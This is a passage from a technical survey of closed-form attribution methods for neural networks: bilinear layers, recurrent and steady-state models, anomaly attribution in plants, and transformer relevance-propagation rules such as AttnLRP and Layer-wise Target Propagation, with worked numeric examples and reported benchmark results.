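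This account implies that induction heads should work on any repeated text, even gibberish. Elhage and colleagues tested a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the expected tokens. Activations from ordinary text alone would have given less reason to expect this result. But the number of head pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples grows with the cube. The method also omits the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

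### MLPs without the elementwise nonlinearity

In a gated MLP, a common design in current language models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied networks that omit the nonlinear function. Neuron $a$ then computes

$$(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}\, v_{aj}\, x_i x_j .$$

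The products $w_{ai}v_{aj}$ form a third-order tensor, which is a table with three indices, one for the neuron and two for the pair of inputs it multiplies. To analyse one output direction, such as the one that raises the logit for the digit 5, we weight each neuron's part of the table by its effect on that output and add the parts up. The result is a matrix $Q$, and the output is $x^\top Q x$. Since $x_i x_j$ equals $x_j x_i$, we can make $Q$ symmetric without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_k$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, so

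$$x^\top Q x = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(q_k \cdot x)^2 .$$

For example, the matrix for the product $x_1 x_2$ has 0.5 in both off-diagonal places and zeros elsewhere. At (2, 3), the eigenvector along the sum of the inputs has eigenvalue 0.5 and contributes 6.25. The eigenvector along their difference has eigenvalue −0.5 and contributes −0.25. Together they give the output, 6, with no interaction left to allocate. Removing the part of the input that lies along one eigenvector changes the output by exactly that eigenvector's term, and the effects of removing several eigenvectors add up. No additive scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ can match the effects of removing those inputs in this way. The decomposition avoids the problem by scoring directions instead of inputs, but each output needs its own set of directions.

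Whether those directions mean anything depends on the trained network. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the eigenvalues had appreciable size. The main eigenvectors for the digit 5 look like detectors for its top stroke and lower curve. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%, and the top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical directions.

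Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on a task from a public interpretability challenge, in which a hidden rule labelled each image by its similarity to one target picture or to that picture's negative. One large eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector computed that similarity. Earlier researchers had needed the dataset, a hint and several methods to interpret the original network, which was not bilinear.

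In the most convincing test, Pearce and colleagues used only the network's weights to build faint patterns that should make it mistake other digits for a 3. Adding these patterns to images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same patterns with their pixels shuffled.

The language results are weaker. In a six-layer transformer trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a learned feature that is active on negations such as "not" and promotes positive words. It activates only when the layer's input contains both a negation feature and features that promote negative words. Two eigenvectors reproduced its activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but most features in three language models had a correlation above 0.75 with their two-eigenvector approximation on inputs where the feature was active.

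Replacing a gated layer with a bilinear one gives a description of the layer that holds for every input, whereas freezing the gate gives a linear formula for one input only. The change seems to reduce performance only slightly. In reported experiments, bilinear layers matched gated ones for the same training time and did slightly worse for the same amount of data. The method does not apply to ordinary models as they are, but *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) reports that fine-tuning can turn TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, into a bilinear one.

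Depth is the more serious limitation. One bilinear layer produces products of two inputs, two layers produce products of up to four, and $L$ layers up to $2^L$. The number of eigenvectors in the earlier paper's full decomposition grows exponentially with depth, and the paper concludes that the decomposition is unlikely to be useful for very large models or for realistic ones with attention. Pearce and colleagues instead analyse one layer at a time. For the inner layers of a language model, they take the output directions from learned features, so that analysis still depends on a dataset.

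### Recurrent models

A linear recurrent model keeps a state $h_t$ that it updates with each new input:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y = C h_T .$$

Starting from a state of zero and substituting each step into the next gives

$$y = \sum_{s=1}^{T} C A^{T-s} B\, x_s .$$

Each term is one input's share of the output. With $A = 0.5$, $B = C = 1$ and inputs 4, 2 and 1, the state goes from 4 to 4 to 3. The shares are 0.25 × 4 = 1, 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1. The oldest input is four times as large as the newest, but only a quarter of it remains in the final state. Because the output is linear in the inputs, gradients, integrated gradients and removal all give the same shares.

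Selective state-space models, a family of sequence models that includes Mamba, let $A$ and $B$ depend on the current input, so the model can keep some inputs for a long time and quickly overwrite others. The shares become

$$C_T A_T A_{T-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s\, x_s ,$$

and they still add up to the output. In effect they describe a frozen model, which holds each $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ at the value it had in the original run.

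Suppose the example above skips blanks, so that $A_t$ is 0.5 for any nonzero input but 1 when $x_t = 0$. The original run contains no blanks, so the output and the shares are the same as before. But removing an input now also changes $A_t$.

| Removed input | Share from the formula | Drop in output if $A$ is always 0.5 | Drop in output if the model skips blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 4$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
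| $x_2 = 2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_3 = 1$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Without $x_3$, the state stays at 4 instead of shrinking to 2 and gaining 1, so the output rises from 3 to 4. The formula credits $x_3$ with the 1 it added but does not subtract the 2 it erased. An input's share can therefore have the wrong sign as a prediction of the effect of removing that input, even though the shares sum exactly to the output. Real selective models have smoother gates, but the formula omits the same effect in them.

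### Steady states and loops

Other recurrent systems receive a constant input and settle down. Let $W_{ij}$ be the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. A steady state satisfies $h = Wh + x$, which we can rearrange to $(I - W)h = x$ and solve:

$$h = (I - W)^{-1} x = x + Wx + W^2x + \cdots$$

The inverse $G = (I-W)^{-1}$ has to exist, and the series converges if every eigenvalue of $W$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Each term in the series is the signal that has crossed a given number of connections. Input $x_j$ contributes $G_{ij}x_j$ to unit $i$, which is again exactly what removing the input would take away.

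Connections behave differently from inputs. For two units with $W_{12} = W_{21} = 0.5$ and input $x = (1, 0)$, the steady state is $h_1 = 4/3$ and $h_2 = 2/3$. Cutting the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 leaves unit 1 with only its own input of 1, so $h_1$ falls by 1/3.

The gradient of $h_1$ with respect to that connection is $G_{12}h_1 = 2/3 \times 4/3 = 8/9$, and multiplying it by the weight of 0.5 predicts a fall of 4/9. This is a third higher than the actual fall of 1/3 because the signal goes round the loop repeatedly. The signal adds 1/4 to $h_1$ after one lap, 1/16 after two, and so on, for a total of 1/3. Gradient times weight multiplies each contribution by the number of times the signal crossed the connection, which gives $1 \times 1/4 + 2 \times 1/16 + 3 \times 1/64 + \cdots = 4/9$.

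This error has an exact correction. Cutting a connection of weight $w$ from unit $j$ to unit $i$ lowers unit $k$ by

$$\frac{w\, G_{ki}\, h_j}{1 + w\, G_{ji}} .$$

The numerator is gradient times weight. The denominator corrects for signals that return from $i$ to $j$ and cross the connection again. Here it is 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 4/3, and 4/9 divided by 4/3 is 1/3. If the connection is not part of any loop, $G_{ji}$ is zero and gradient times weight is exact. So we can compute the effect of cutting any single connection in a linear network without rerunning it. The separate effects of cutting two connections on the same path still don't sum to the effect of cutting both, because the strength of a path is the product of its weights.

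### Nonlinear dynamics

If the update is a nonlinear function, $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, there is no fixed matrix $A$ to raise to a power. The closest substitute is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output of $F$ with respect to every input. With $J_t$ for the slopes with respect to the previous state, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_s} = J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_{s+1}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_s} .$$

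This has the same form as $A^{T-s}B$, but it is exactly the gradient that backpropagation computes. Multiplying it by $x_s$ gives gradient times input, with all that method's weaknesses, which can compound over time. If every step squares the state, then after $n$ steps gradient times input returns $2^n$ times the output. In a selective model, the gradient also includes how $x_s$ changes its own $A_s$ and $B_s$, which the frozen formula omits. So when the dynamics are nonlinear, knowing the equations of motion lets us compute gradients exactly, but not contributions.

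Exact slopes are still useful for checking a trained network. Weather forecasters have long computed such products of Jacobians from physical equations to trace how small errors grow. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used them to test a neural network that imitates the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection known for its chaos:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z .$$

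The only nonlinear terms are the products $xz$ and $xy$, which make the slopes depend on the current state. The system's path traces two lobes, like a butterfly's wings, and small changes near the centre determine which lobe it enters next. The network takes the three variables as input and forecasts them 0.25 time units ahead. Its forecasts explain 99.99% of the variance on held-out data.

Higgs and colleagues computed three references from the equations, without using the network. The first is the slope, the second multiplies the slope by the state, as gradient times input does, and the third averages the slope along a path from a baseline, as integrated gradients does. They then applied seven attribution methods to the network and compared the results with each reference. Methods matched the sign of their own type of reference in 90% to 100% of cases and that of another type in 65% to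 76%. The types differed much more in the sizes of the scores, which had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference for every method except one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, and only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference of another type. Most of the methods would therefore have looked poor if only one reference had been treated as the truth.

The high scores are weaker evidence for the methods than they seem, because each reference applies a method's own formula to the physical slopes in place of the network's. The plain gradient is exactly the network's slope, so when it disagrees with the physical slope, the network has learned the wrong slope and the method has made no error. The comparison therefore tests the network more than the methods, and it cannot show which formula predicts the effects of removing an input.

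In this test of the network, six of the seven methods surprisingly agreed better with their matching reference in the unstable region between the lobes, where the forecasts were worse. Agreement was poor on the lobes, where the forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues attribute this to errors growing slowly on the lobes, so that a network with many different wrong slopes can still forecast well there. They also describe work by Tian and colleagues on GraphCast, a neural weather model whose slopes were numerically exact but overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten compared with a conventional weather model. In that case, a faithful attribution should look wrong to a meteorologist, because it would reflect the model's overestimate.

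### Explaining a plant instead of a model

Engineers often want to know why a physical system, such as a machine or a factory, malfunctioned. They rarely have its exact equations, so they fit a simpler model to its data.

Takada and Shingaki (2026), in *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, fit linear equations in which each variable depends on earlier ones plus its own disturbance. As with a steady state, the solution involves $(I - B)^{-1}$, where $B$ contains the fitted strengths. They use Shapley values to attribute the rise in an alarm score to changes in the equations and changes in the disturbances. With $d$ variables there are $2d$ possible changes, and a direct calculation would have to evaluate every subset of them.

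Takada and Shingaki avoid this by restricting the alarm score to quadratic functions of the variables, a form that many standard alarms already have. The average score then depends only on means, variances and covariances, which their method propagates through the equations. They write each Shapley value as an integral of a polynomial along a path, and a sum over $d$ points evaluates that integral exactly. The method is therefore exact, though the integral stretches the definition of "closed-form". A problem with 1,000 possible changes took about 11 minutes.

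The method was tested on a laboratory light tunnel with 22 measured channels, in which experimenters had changed one variable at a time. It ranked the changed variable first in all 16 interventions. A version that used only the observed shifts, without tracing them through the equations, did so in 12. This is good evidence that tracing the shifts matters, although one apparatus is a narrow test. The method also requires knowing the order in which variables influence each other, and it excludes feedback loops.

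Industrial plants are full of feedback loops. Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026), in *From Graphs to Gradients*, allow for them by giving up on the direction of influence. They describe the plant by an energy function, borrowed from statistical physics, which is low for normal combinations of readings and high for abnormal ones:

$$E(x) = \sum_{i} \phi_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} \phi_{ij}(x_i, x_j) .$$

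The first sum covers individual variables, and the second covers pairs connected by the plant's layout or control logic. A variable's local score is the size of the slope $|\partial E/\partial x_i|$ or, for an on/off variable, the difference in energy between its two settings.

Suppose a sensor reads 2 while two related sensors both read 8, and each disagreement between the first sensor and another adds half its square to the energy. The first sensor then scores 12 and the others score 6 each, so the sensor that disagrees with both others has the highest score. With only one related sensor, both would have scored 6, and the scores would not have shown which one was faulty. Evangelatos and colleagues rely on engineers' knowledge of the plant to infer causes and effects from such scores.

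The local score is a gradient of the energy and has a simple formula for a given energy function. A second, global score measures how fixing one variable changes the typical energy and the uncertainty of all the others. Computing the global score requires random sampling, so only the local score is closed-form.

The test used data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed where researchers staged attacks and recorded which sensors and actuators the attacks affected. In one scenario, an attacker makes a tank's level sensor report a constant low value, so the controller keeps the inflow pump running and the outlet valve shut, and the tank overflows. Evangelatos and colleagues compared their scores with those of GNNExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections of a graph. GNNExplainer searches for a small set of connections and features that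 preserves the network's prediction.

As the number of variables in the analysis increased, the energy method's top-ranked variable went from rarely correct to always correct, while GNNExplainer's was almost never correct. On a measure of the whole ranking, both methods got worse with more variables, but the energy method's lead widened. The energy method also ran faster on large systems.

These results support the energy method as a way to find attacked equipment. They are weak evidence about the faithfulness of GNNExplainer, because the test compared its explanations with the attacked parts of the plant rather than the inputs the neural network relied on. If the network predicted an overflow from a downstream flow meter, a faithful explanation would name the flow meter, but that answer would count as wrong in this test.

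## How do closed-form methods get past attention, gates and normalisation?

Direct logit attribution is exact, but it doesn't follow a component's output through later layers. A formula that does has to handle the softmax that sets the attention weights, the gates and activation functions in the MLPs, and the normalisation that rescales the residual stream before each layer. Closed-form methods either treat these as fixed or pass credit through them using a rule in place of the true derivative.

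### Freezing the nonlinear parts

A frozen model is linear because everything left in it is matrix multiplication and addition. For example, take one token position and two layers. When frozen, the layers are matrices $F_1$ and $F_2$, and each adds its output to the stream. If $x$ is the initial vector and $t$ is the unembedding direction of the target token, divided by the final normalisation factor, the logit is

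$$t \cdot (I + F_2)(I + F_1)\,x = t\cdot x + t\cdot F_1 x + t\cdot F_2 x + t\cdot F_2F_1 x .$$

Each term is one path from the input to the logit. The number of paths doubles with every layer, but we don't need to list them. Over a whole prompt, the frozen logit is $\sum_i g_i \cdot x_i$ plus a constant, where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of the frozen logit with respect to $x_i$. The constant comes from the biases and belongs to no input. The paths that start at token $i$ therefore sum to $g_i \cdot x_i$, which is gradient times input in the frozen model. One backward pass computes this for every token and component.

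Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed how to do this in a few lines of code in *XAI for Transformers*. They apply deep-learning software's "detach" command, which treats a quantity as a constant when computing gradients, to the attention weights and normalisation factors. They then run ordinary gradient times input. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) points out that the result matches the linearised transformer of Elhage and colleagues and older rules for the gates in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

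Gradient-times-input loses almost all the attribution at a normalisation step. Doubling the step's input leaves its output unchanged, so the slope in the direction of the input is zero. Ali and colleagues prove that the scores before the step sum to only $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \text{variance})$ times the sum of the scores after it, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The sum is also wrong in attention heads, because an input affects the output through both the values and the attention weights, and the gradient counts both.

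The effect appears in the earlier two-component example, where A adds (3, 0) to the stream, B adds (0, 4), and the normalised logit is 0.6.

| | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Frozen model | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Measured removal | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Freezing restores completeness and gives the exact effect of removing A. But it misses B's effect, which the ordinary gradient had almost right.

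The exchange seems worthwhile on trained models. Ali and colleagues started with blank tokens and restored the real ones in order of their attribution scores, measuring how quickly the model became confident in the correct class. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, gradient times input scored 0.847. Detaching only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, detaching only the normalisation factors raised it to 0.907, and detaching both raised it to 0.908. Detaching both did best on all nine datasets, which included tweets, molecules and handwritten digits. Most of the gain came from detaching the normalisation factors, and on longer film reviews detaching attention alone made the results slightly worse.

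The linear structure can also be used in the forward direction. DecompX, a method for models like BERT (an older transformer that reads text in both directions), splits the stream into one vector per input token and carries these vectors through the layers separately, approximating the activation function. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025) masked the words that each method scored highest. On SST-2, BERT's confidence in its prediction fell by an average of 0.574 with DecompX, 0.367 with integrated gradients, 0.339 with gradient times input and 0.245 with words chosen at random.

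### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reaches similar formulas from a different principle. The principle is conservation, a strict form of completeness in which the shares of the output that LRP passes back, called relevances, must have the same sum at every layer. For a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i$, the standard rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j ,$$

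where the small $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each input gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed. An activation function has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes straight through, which gives the ratio of output to input in place of the slope. Early implementations for transformers applied no such rule in the MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), and used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

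*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extended the rules to the attention weights. Freezing these weights shows which information a head moved, but not why the head attended to the token it came from. An attention head multiplies its weights by its values, and the weights come from a softmax over products of queries and keys. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so if the factors are 2 and 3 and the relevance is their product, 6, each factor receives 3.

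The softmax is harder, because its output is not zero when its inputs are. With $N$ inputs of zero it returns $1/N$ for each. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that part of the output belongs to no input, and they assign this part to a hidden bias term. For the rest they use the slope at the observed point. With $z_i$ for the pre-softmax scores and $a_i$ for the attention weights, the rule is

$$R(z_i) = z_i\Bigl(R(a_i) - a_i\sum_j R(a_j)\Bigr).$$

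Suppose a head attends to two tokens with pre-softmax scores of 1.1 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens' values are 4 and 0, so the head outputs 3. Attribution on the frozen model assigns all 3 to the first token's value. AttnLRP splits the 3 equally between that value and the first attention weight. The softmax rule then passes 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) = 0.41 of the weight's 1.5 to the first pre-softmax score, and the query and key share this equally. The bias term absorbs the other 1.09, so the attributions sum to 1.91 rather than 3. For comparison, setting the first pre-softmax score to zero would make the two weights equal and lower the output by 1, to 2.

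Achtibat and colleagues regard the relevance in the bias term as preserved, since LRP has always treated biases as extra neurons, but some of it is still missing from the sum of the actual inputs' scores. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) finds that relevance is also lost through the positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer the order of its tokens, which existing rules ignore. *LIG* (2026) avoids propagation rules by applying integrated gradients across each module, which preserves completeness at the module's boundaries. This requires a numerical integral, so the method is not closed-form.

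These methods all multiply an input by some version of a gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes LRP in this form, as one backward pass with modified slopes at the nonlinear steps. The methods differ in the slopes they drop or rewrite:

| Method | Attention weights | MLP activation functions | Normalisation factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | True slope | True slope | True slope |
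| Ali and colleagues' detached model | Held constant | True slope | Held constant |
| AttnLRP | True softmax slope, at half strength | Output divided by input | Held constant |

### Gradients and relevance rules as one family

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes gradients and another set of LRP rules in a single framework, a two-player game on a ReLU network. Play starts at the output neuron and moves backward along the connections. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues to an earlier neuron, and the turn passes to the opponent if the move follows a connection with a negative weight. Each sequence of moves also has a weight, and an input's score is the total weight of the sequences that reach it on one player's turn minus the total for those that reach it on the other player's turn.

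The resulting method depends on how play moves between neurons. If the probability of following a connection is proportional to the size of its weight, the scores equal the gradient. If the probability is proportional to the connection's contribution on this input, the scores follow the αβ-rule, a version of LRP that handles positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the positive share by α and the negative share by β, where α − β = 1 to preserve the total.

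Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 6 and −2, and its relevance is their sum, 4. The standard LRP rule returns 6 and −2. The αβ-rule returns 8 and −4 with α = 2 and β = 1, or 4 and 0 with α = 1 and β = 0. All three pairs add up to 4, but only 6 and −2 are the effects of removing each input. So the αβ-rules can be wrong even about a single linear step, where an exact answer exists.

The framework's theorems hold for ReLU networks, and for attention only when the attention pattern is frozen, so they exclude AttnLRP's softmax rule. The paper also derives new methods by changing the game's rules. On a vision transformer, one of these concentrated its attribution inside the outlines of objects better than any other method tested, with a localisation score of 0.711 against 0.644, but AttnLRP did better on tests that removed the top-scored pixels. A map that stays on the object may look convincing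 even if the model relied on the background.

A test with random weights is more worrying. When random weights replaced the trained ones in the vision transformer, maps from the unmodified αβ-rule still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original maps, the highest of any method. The paths through the network, however, differed about as much as those of two random networks. Any part of a map that stays the same after this replacement can't depend on what the model learned.

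### Layer-wise Target Propagation

A frozen model can be expensive to use if each component needs its own forward pass. DePass, a 2025 method, carries each component's vector forward through the frozen layers, so its cost grows with the number of components. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, send the output direction backward instead. For a linear layer $M$,

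$$t \cdot (Mx) = (M^\top t)\cdot x ,$$

so it makes no difference whether we carry $x$ forward to meet $t$ or $t$ backward to meet $x$. There are many components but only one target.

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) first runs the model and stores its activations. It then takes the unembedding vector of the target token and works back from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it computes the direction in the layer's input that would push the output towards the target. It adds this to the existing direction because the residual stream also bypasses the layer. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction where that output joins the stream. Unlike direct logit attribution, this score includes effects through later layers.

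A gated neuron needs special treatment because it multiplies a gate by a value. Write its output as $\sigma(s)\,v$, where $s$ and $v$ are weighted sums of the input and $\sigma$ is the activation function. Holding the gate fixed makes the neuron linear in $v$. Holding $v$ fixed and replacing $\sigma(s)$ with $s$ times the constant ratio $\sigma(s)/s$ makes it linear in $s$. Each path accounts for the neuron's whole contribution, so adding them together would count it twice. This is the error that made gradient times input return 12 for a product of 6. LTP prevents it with weights that sum to one:

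$$\text{direction sent back} = \mu_{\text{value}}\,(\text{value path}) + \mu_{\text{gate}}\,(\text{gate path}), \qquad \mu_{\text{value}} + \mu_{\text{gate}} = 1 .$$

If a gate of 2 multiplies a value of 3, the scores are $6\mu_{\text{gate}}$ and $6\mu_{\text{value}}$. Setting $\mu_{\text{gate}}$ to zero freezes the gate, and equal weights split the credit equally. The scores always add up to 6, so completeness doesn't help choose the weights.

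LTP splits the credit for an attention head among three paths, through its values, queries and keys, with default weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. It uses AttnLRP's approximation for the softmax. AttnLRP splits the credit in the same proportions, so with these defaults LTP's formulas for attention heads and gated neurons match AttnLRP's apart from small stabilising terms. The experiments don't include AttnLRP, so they are better evidence of how this family of rules compares with other methods than of what LTP's own additions contribute.

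The softmax approximation also breaks completeness. On 200 factual prompts, Jantsch and colleagues found that the bias term absorbed about 2.3% of the relevance per layer, a loss that accumulates over the model's 32 layers. At the input, the normalised gap between the summed scores and the logit was 0.73, where zero would be perfect. Gradient times input had a gap of 1.01, about what scores that sum to zero would give.

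Jantsch and colleagues ran removal and keeping tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three datasets. Known 1000 contains factual statements to complete, SQuAD contains questions about a paragraph, and IMDb contains film reviews to classify. The removal test replaces the embeddings of the top-scored tokens with zeros, and the keeping test replaces the embeddings of all the other tokens. The table summarises the probability of the correct answer across different numbers of removed or kept tokens. A better attribution method gives a lower probability in the removal test and a higher one in the keeping test.

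| Method | Known 1000: remove / keep | SQuAD: remove / keep | IMDb: remove / keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 5.8 / 33.9 | 17.7 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 99.5 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 5.3 / 24.8 | 22.0 / 82.0 | 79.7 / 91.6 |
| Attention weights, average | 6.6 / 25.8 | 17.1 / 89.5 | 79.9 / 91.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.9 / 24.5 | 17.9 / 79.5 | 81.3 / 92.4 |
| DePass | 9.2 / 25.5 | 19.3 / 78.5 | 85.5 / 69.7 |
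| Random | 14.2 / 22.8 | 50.6 / 52.4 | 84.4 / 85.9 |

LTP has the best combined result on every dataset. Its lead is large on the reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. On SQuAD, average attention weights do almost as well overall. They also do slightly better than LTP at removal, as does last-layer attention on Known 1000. When the answer is in one short phrase, finding where the model attends may be enough.

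The model was not trained on zeroed embeddings, so some of the measured change may come from the unfamiliar inputs. The test also suits LTP, because the dot product of an embedding with the target direction compares that embedding with zero. A test that replaced words with other words might rank the methods differently.

Jantsch and colleagues then scored attention heads and MLP neurons. On Known 1000, keeping only the top-scored components gave a score of 123.5 for LTP and 81.4 for attribution patching. A value above 100 means that the reduced model was more confident than the full one. On a task about names, however, LTP had a combined score of 86.9, below the 92.9 of a baseline that ranked heads by the size of their activations. This is partly because LTP attributes a single logit, so it does not credit components that help the answer by lowering competing logits.

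On 200 prompts from the same task, they also compared LTP with activation patching, which avoids zeroed embeddings, for all 1,024 heads. LTP's scores and the measured effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The Spearman correlation was 0.905 among heads with an appreciable measured effect but only 0.39 among all heads. About 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise, but someone using LTP to avoid activation patching would not know in advance which heads to leave out. The results support using LTP to find the few important heads but not to rank the rest.

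Speed is its clearest advantage. On SQuAD, LTP took 129 seconds, while activation patching and DePass each took about an hour and a half.

The weights still have to be chosen. Scores for input tokens worked best with 50% to 70% of the weight on values, but scores for components worked best with only about 20%. Jantsch and colleagues recommend equal weights as a compromise. If there were one correct way to divide interactions, the best weights should not depend so much on whether we score tokens or components.

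### Credit through queries and keys

*Every Component Is a Lookup* presents Unpack, a method that traces credit back along named paths. It treats both attention heads and MLPs as lookups, in which scores select from a set of stored vectors. Unpack first divides a component's credit among the vectors it selected, then among the earlier components responsible for the selection. It repeats this until all the credit reaches the input tokens. In an attention head, the credit can follow the keys alone or be split equally among the keys, queries and values.

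The paper tests this on indirect object identification. Given "Ann and Tom sat down. Tom passed the salt to", a model should continue with "Ann". Earlier research found how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, does this. Some attention heads detect that a name occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this signal to steer other heads, called name movers, away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

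With the best version of Unpack, the correct name received the most credit on 97 of 100 prompts. When credit followed only the keys, the correct name came first on 21 prompts, or 58 if we ignore the start-of-text marker, which tends to receive misplaced credit. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the full version ranked the correct name first every time.

This test is easy, because the answer appears in the prompt and any method that traces a copied word back to its source should find it. A better test compares the two mentions of "Tom". When Unpack attributed the logit of the repeated name minus that of the correct one, the first mention received a credit of 22 and the second received 7. In control prompts without a repeated name, a name in the second position received 24 for its own logit. Unpack therefore detected the suppression of the repeated name as well as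 the copying. The first mention also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models.

The result depends on a stabilising constant. Unpack divides credit by sums whose positive and negative terms can nearly cancel, and dividing by such a small sum can produce very large scores. The constant prevents this by setting a minimum size for the divisor. On ten prompts, the first mention of the name received 10 points more than the second with the usual minimum, but 37 points less without one.

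The paper also ran knockouts on the Pythia models. For a sample of components, it subtracted the component's vector from the inputs to all later attention layers, or all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the average Spearman correlation between this damage and the scores for how strongly a component drives later ones was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. These correlations are high, but they validate only those scores, not the credit that finally reaches the tokens. The sample was also spread across the range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. The paper describes Unpack as showing what the model did compute, not what it would compute after a change.

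### The comparison with leave-one-out

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, tested relevance propagation against single removal, which they call by its other common name, leave-one-out. They begin with a product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A network can compute this in either of two orders, and AttnLRP's equal split gives different answers:

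| Computation | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Single removal, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The dependence on the order of multiplication is a more serious problem than the mismatch with single removals, which no complete method could avoid here. The two networks respond identically to every change in their inputs, so no test on the inputs could justify scoring them differently.

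You and colleagues confirmed this on small image classifiers with a simplified form of attention that leaves out the softmax. They compared two versions of the same classifier that multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at 0.79 with each other and at about zero with single removal. Integrated gradients gave both versions the same scores, but these correlated at −0.37 with single removal, so consistency did not make the method faithful to that intervention. Standard attention cannot be reordered directly in this way because it has a softmax between the two multiplications.

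The next experiment used BERT on two sets of film reviews. The last two columns of the table show the gap between removing tokens from the bottom of the ranking and removing them from the top. A larger gap is better.

| Method | Correlation with single removal: SST | Correlation with single removal: IMDb | Removal gap: SST | Removal gap: IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detached model | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
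| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Single removal | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, Ali et al.'s detached model agreed with single removal much better than AttnLRP did. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, because the detached model sends no credit through the softmax. When they froze the softmax instead of using AttnLRP's rule, one layer at a time, agreement improved most for the middle and later layers. The difference between the two methods almost vanished on IMDb, whose reviews are longer.

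The critique shows that adding a rule for the softmax can make the scores worse at predicting the effect of removing a single word, but AttnLRP did not do worse on every test. Its ranking had the larger removal gap of the two relevance methods on SST, and both methods had a larger gap than the single-removal ranking on both datasets. A ranking based on removing words one at a time is not necessarily good at choosing a group to remove together.

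### When a frozen part would have changed

Frozen scores exactly predict the effect of removing an input while holding every attention weight, gate and normalisation factor at its original value. Most interventions let these parts change, but the scores should also predict well when an intervention happens to leave them unchanged. For instance, swapping one city's name for another may change what a head copies without changing where it attends.

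In the head with two tokens, the second token has a value of 0, so its frozen score is 0. But it still lowers the output, only by drawing attention away from the first token. If we mask it, all the attention goes to the first token and the output rises from 3 to 4.

Whole mechanisms in language models work through attention in this way. When *Every Component Is a Lookup* traced credit back from the name movers in GPT-2 small, inhibition heads appeared among the query-side contributors every time, with a median rank of 1 among earlier heads, but never among the recorded value-side paths. Attribution through a frozen model follows only the value paths, so it would give the inhibition heads no credit for steering the name movers, which is their main function.

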